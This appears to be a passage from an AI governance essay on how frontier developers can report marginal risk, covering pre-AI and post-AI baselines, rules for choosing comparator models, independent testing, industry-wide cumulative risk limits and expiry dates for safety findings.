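*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends stating which baseline applies. Publishing figures for both the pre-AI and post-AI baselines goes further, because a developer can no longer switch to whichever figure is smaller. Both figures should be in absolute terms, not percentage increases.

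A fixed baseline needs comparators that testers can still use years later. Developers withdraw old closed models, so a stored open-weight model or a group with no AI is a safer choice. Raman and colleagues add that limits should not be so strict that any detectable gain counts as intolerable, since that would punish developers for measuring carefully.

Because a better open model can appear within a month, a developer could commit to a rule for choosing the comparison model instead of naming one. For example, the rule could select the open-weight model that scores highest on a stated hacking test 30 days before release. This resembles the AI Diffusion rule's procedure, but uses a hacking test instead of general benchmarks. If a stronger model comes out during testing, the developer can add it and still publish the original comparison.

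**Independent testing** is the most useful remedy for biased comparators, because it replaces a rival's publicity with a measurement. AISI already tests open-weight models, but closed models are harder to test properly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites evidence that testers who see only a model's outputs miss some risks, and only a few well-funded organisations can do deeper testing. It also lists proposals to protect assessors from the companies they assess: pooled funding, rotating assignments from a regulator's list, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

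Anthropic has adopted some protections of this kind. Its outside reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. Its trust must approve them, and they can publish their concerns. But Anthropic still selects them, and their job is to review its report rather than test its rivals' models.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that companies share enough about their safeguards, publicly or privately, to show that their own are at least as strict as the current industry standard. Sharing would reduce mistakes about hidden protections. The standard could still fall if all the companies weakened their safeguards together.

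Excluding a developer's own releases from the baseline removes the reward for publishing a dangerous model first. It also makes the estimate less accurate as a prediction, because the earlier weights remain available whoever published them. To address this, a developer can report one figure with its own releases in the baseline and one without. Two companies could still get around the rule by each publishing models and citing the other's, but a running total that covers both companies would prevent this.

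Suppose three companies each keep a running total of the risk they add and stop at a 20% increase. If their increases compound, the overall risk rises by 73%. The total therefore has to cover the whole industry, so a regulator or another trusted body must collect the estimates and decide how much each company may add, but no such body exists.

A single company can more simply compare each new model with the last one it fully assessed, instead of the last one it released. Anthropic's trigger for an extra risk analysis works roughly this way, because Anthropic compares new models with those whose risks it has already analysed in public. Small capability gains across unassessed models then add up until one model triggers the analysis.

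Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a developer materially changes its own model's training data, later training, design, tools or form of release. Setting an expiry date on findings would also account for changes by other developers, such as a rival strengthening its filters or publishing new weights. A finding that no open model has a dangerous cyber skill should probably expire within about four months, the lower end of AISI's recent estimate of how far open models lag.

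The rule must also specify what happens when a finding expires. Under the 1979 export law, the licence requirement lapsed if Commerce published late, which favoured the exporter. An AI rule could do the opposite and require the developer to restore its stronger safeguards until it renews the finding. The developer benefits from the finding, so it would have a reason to keep the evidence current. This requirement would not help once the developer had published the weights.
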